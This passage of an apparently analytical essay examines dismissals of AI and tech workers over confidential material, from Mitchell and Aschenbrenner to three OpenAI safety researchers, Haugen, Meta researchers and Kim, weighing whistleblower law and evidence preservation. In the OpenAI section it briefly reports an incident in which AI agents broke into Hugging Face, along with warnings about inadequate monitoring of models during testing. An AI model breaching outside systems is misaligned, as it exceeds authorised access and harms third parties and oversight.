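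Google said Mitchell's account had moved thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts. It did not say who owned those accounts. Its security system locked her out automatically. After a review of about five weeks, Google fired her for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. She is not publicly known to have sued, and she later joined the AI company Hugging Face.

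Messages about Gebru's treatment might have been relevant to a discrimination complaint, so Mitchell could have asked a court to weigh her reasons for collecting them, as judges did in *Niswander* and *Quinlan*. But if Google's count was right, she would have had to justify thousands of files, some containing colleagues' personal data. She also lost access to anything she had not collected before the lockout.

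### Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that the company accused Aschenbrenner and a colleague of leaking information.

On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He described this as normal practice at the company. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

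He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending a memo to some board members after a security incident. In the memo, he warned that the company's defenses against foreign spies were too weak. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. He is not publicly known to have sued. He later published a widely read series of essays about AI and started an investment fund.

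If his account is accurate, part of the problem was that he decided for himself what was sensitive. An employee can breach a confidentiality agreement by sharing a document even after removing every technical detail. A manager's written approval to share the edited version would have been much better evidence than his own judgment.

Aschenbrenner's security memo to the board was a different kind of disclosure because it stayed inside the company. Ilya Sutskever also sent critical memos to directors, at their request, and OpenAI did not fire him for it. California's whistleblower statute probably would not have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo, since weak security at an AI lab did not obviously break any law in 2023. A similar memo would have a better chance of protection today. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased model weights, and an employee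 can report a company that ignores its own framework.

### Three safety researchers, OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI's most disputed dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Riley reports that the company confirmed dismissing three people, whom it did not name, for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, they were safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organization.

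A week later, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni identified themselves in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

It is still unclear what the three supposedly shared, or with whom. Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a research organization OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Later reports focused on a different recipient, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with him (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of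 cybersecurity incidents’*). The suspected leak involved model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

OpenAI has given its reasons only in general terms. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That conflicts with what Korbak says he heard at his dismissal. On 9 October the company named the three by first name and said a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

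Each researcher gave a different explanation:

- Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still check how a model reaches its answers. The letter describes him as coordinating with board members and top executives, checking in with his managers, and removing sensitive details before he shared anything.
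- Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. They did not. She opened a sensitive email by accident, and according to the letter she told the executive within minutes.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They mention rumors that someone had shared a board-level memo, and write that OpenAI never raised it with them. Constantin reports a broader denial, that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The letter says only that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs", which leaves room for disagreement about what their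 jobs allowed.

The records that could settle much of this are probably on OpenAI's systems. An IT ticket would show when Wang asked for access to the mailbox to be removed. Balesni's messages to his managers would show what they approved, and Korbak's messages would show what OpenAI had told him about dealing with METR. But Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and that he was given the reason only verbally. An employee in that position should write down the exact words as soon as she gets home. An evaluator who regularly works with outside testers could also keep a list of approvals, with dates and names but no technical content, so that a lawyer would know which messages to demand.

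Setting Signal messages to disappear does not show that anyone shared a secret, because many people use the feature for ordinary privacy. But if the conversations were harmless, the researchers may have lost the best proof of it, and the timer would normally have deleted Greenblatt's copies too. OpenAI has a similar problem if its case depends on deleted messages. However, its January 2026 policy lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so it may be able to justify a dismissal under its own rules without proving what the messages contained.

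The reported phone checks also show that an investigation can reach work conversations on a personal device. California generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' personal accounts and messages, but it lets them request content they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Employees who get such a request should speak to a lawyer before answering. Refusing may put their jobs at risk, and deleting messages at that point could be spoliation.

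On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, which is similar to what the right-to-warn letter had asked for two years earlier.

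The three don't fit the label "whistleblower" well, because they say they were doing assigned work with outside experts, not reporting a violation. A retaliation claim would need an earlier protected report that OpenAI knew about, and their public letter doesn't qualify because they wrote it after losing their jobs. SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to METR or Redwood Research, even about a catastrophic risk, because neither is on the law's list of recipients.

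The House letter cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings, according to Constantin.

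### Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), worked on election-related misinformation and other civic harms. Before she resigned in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Much of this material was open to employees well outside the teams that produced it.

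Frances Haugen gave internal Facebook documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress. She was already in contact with a reporter when she got help from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that contradicted its own research. A group of news organizations also obtained the redacted copies that Congress received.

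Haugen had already left Facebook, so the company did not have to give a reason for dismissing her. It publicly attacked her knowledge of the subject, stressing that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Mark Zuckerberg said her documents were being used to paint a false picture of the company. Haugen said she copied so much because she wanted enough evidence that nobody could question whether it was real.

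At a Senate hearing that September, a Facebook executive promised not to retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate. The promise did not clearly cover her disclosures to the press, which neither Rule 21F-17 nor the trade-secret immunity would have protected. Facebook is not publicly known to have sued her. It may have had a good contract claim, but suing a witness whom senators from both parties had praised would have brought the documents more attention.

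Haugen's disclosures also led Facebook to preserve other evidence. In October 2021 it told employees to keep internal documents and communications dating back to 2016 because governments had opened inquiries. The evaluator's lawyer would try to get the same result for one thread with a preservation letter. No SEC penalty resulting from Haugen's complaints is publicly known, but dozens of US states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users.

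### The Meta researchers, 2025

Haugen's case may also have made Meta more cautious about what its researchers wrote down. In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former employees, also represented by Whistleblower Aid, had given Congress internal documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects after Haugen's leak. Its lawyers suggested that researchers could involve lawyers in their work so that attorney-client privilege would cover it, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

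Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10, through a Meta headset. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered the deletion of the recording and the written notes of the teenager's account.

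Meta denied suppressing research. It called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

That law could justify deleting a recording that identified the younger boy. It is a weaker reason for deleting every note of the allegation, since a researcher could have written it down without names or other identifying details. Sattizahn's memory of the interview is now part of the evidence. He has said Meta fired him in 2024 after disputes over limits on his research, so he may have a grievance against the company. But he gave his account to the Senate under oath.

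That October, a judge in Washington, DC, found in a lawsuit by the city's attorney general that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She ruled that the communications were not protected by attorney-client privilege, which does not cover legal advice sought to further a crime or fraud. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling did not concern virtual reality, so it does not settle whether Sattizahn's account of Germany is true.

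### Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 to 2026

Devin Kim's case differs because the public dispute is about what he said at work rather than any documents he took. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the suit he filed against xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He joined xAI in 2024 and was promoted to a leadership role within months.

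Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to xAI about its failure to prioritize safety in its Grok chatbot. He says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. According to Kim, Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages.

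xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, so the report contains no stated reason for the dismissal. The case had only just begun at that point, and Kim's claims were untested allegations. By then he had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose work gives him an interest in drawing attention to these risks.

Kim's complaints will be easier to prove if he made them in writing. Claims Journal mentions repeated complaints but no emails or memos. A draft of the canceled presentation, or a calendar invitation for it, could support his account of the timing. Messages in which managers discussed firing him would be more valuable, but they may no longer exist. xAI's former finance chief has sworn that disappearing messages were the default there in the months before Kim lost his job. If that is right, most of those messages would have disappeared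 long before Kim sued, nine months after his dismissal.

California's section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so xAI could also argue that Kim was only predicting them. The wording of his complaint seems designed to address this problem. He says xAI's approach "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 might have suited his concerns better, but it took effect more than three months after xAI fired him.

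### Recipients, quantity, access and lawyers

| Case | Who received the material | How much | Access to it | Lawyer's role, if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Several outside accounts, according to Google | Thousands of files, according to Google | Her own work account | None known before the collection |
| Aschenbrenner | Three outside researchers | One document | He wrote it | None known before he shared it |
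| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Disputed | Not public | Through their jobs; Wang through a delegated mailbox | None known before the dismissals |
| Haugen | SEC, Congress, press | Tens of thousands of pages | Open to many employees | Filed the SEC complaints and handled disclosure to Congress |
| Meta researchers | Congress | Not settled | Through their jobs | Represented them before Congress |
| Kim | Managers, who heard his complaints | No copying reported | Not in dispute | Represents him in his lawsuit |

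The people who went through lawyers to the SEC or Congress seem to have fared better than those accused of sharing material with outside researchers. That fits the law, which protects disclosures to government far more than disclosures to experts or the press. But Haugen had already resigned, and both Meta researchers who testified had left the company, so their employer could no longer fire them. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much it helped to choose a protected recipient and how much it helped to have already left.

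The amount of material an employee took did not predict how the employer would react. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner over a single document, while Facebook is not known to have sued Haugen over tens of thousands of pages. Judges care a great deal about how much an employee took, but they get involved only if there is a lawsuit. The evaluator could copy one thread, satisfy every factor in *Niswander*, and still be fired.

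Permission to read the material did not protect anyone from dismissal either. Aschenbrenner wrote the document he shared, and Korbak and Balesni needed internal information for their work. Their employers objected mainly to where the information went. Wang's case is the exception, because OpenAI reportedly objected to the access itself. She says she had asked to give it up. An employee who can still open a mailbox she no longer needs should keep a record of any request to have her access removed.

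Lawyers may have helped Haugen and the Meta researchers by choosing which laws to cite and what to redact. But Whistleblower Aid probably also accepted them because they already had strong evidence. Such groups can take on only a small share of the people who ask for help, and those no lawyer would represent are less likely to become public examples.

Many other cases never become public. An evaluator who reports a problem, gets it fixed and keeps her job has no reason to go to the press. An employee who accepts a settlement may have promised to keep it secret, and someone who photographs a thread but never shows it to anyone leaves no case to study. The public record therefore overrepresents bitter disputes and well-known companies. It cannot show how often AI labs punish employees for keeping evidence, or whether they do so more than other employers.

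Only two sets of disclosures suggest that going to Congress with a lawyer works. If companies punished half of all employees who did this, two in a row would still escape punishment a quarter of the time. Dismissals also don't prove a cover-up. Google and OpenAI may have had solid evidence of misconduct that they chose not to publish, for reasons such as the privacy of the people they fired.

### The employers' security argument

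AI companies have good reason to fear insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft involving the company's AI computing systems. He had uploaded confidential files to a personal account while working with technology companies in China. xAI has accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking its source code. Free Press Journal reports that the three dismissals at OpenAI followed the arrest of one of the company's engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Nothing connects the alleged bugging to the dismissed researchers, but it helps explain why the company might have been on high alert.

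A security team usually sees that files have moved before it learns why. Mitchell's search for evidence could set off the same alarm as a thief's export, and if the company waited for an explanation, stolen model weights could be out of its reach within hours. Locking the account during an investigation is therefore reasonable. The lock does less harm to the employee if the company also preserves everything in the account, because the files may support her explanation as well as the accusation.

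OpenAI also argues, according to Riley, that safety staff need particular trust because they see sensitive internal research. The company's public statement of 9 October said that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". This argument is partly persuasive. Outside auditors can examine a model only if the company shows them confidential information, and executives will show them less if they expect employees to pass on more than the agreement allows. Sam Altman publicly promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and a serious leak through an evaluator would make that promise much harder to keep.

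But the need for trust doesn't explain why OpenAI, by Korbak's account, gave him its reason only verbally. A company can identify the rule an employee broke, the date and the recipient without publishing the secret. It can also let an investigator from outside management check whether the employee had recently raised a safety concern. Unless it does at least this much, colleagues can't tell a security case from a reprisal, and cautious ones may stop talking to outside experts even when their jobs require it.

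Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. The company could do so without revealing secrets, and a clear written rule would make it easier to prove violations in future dismissals.
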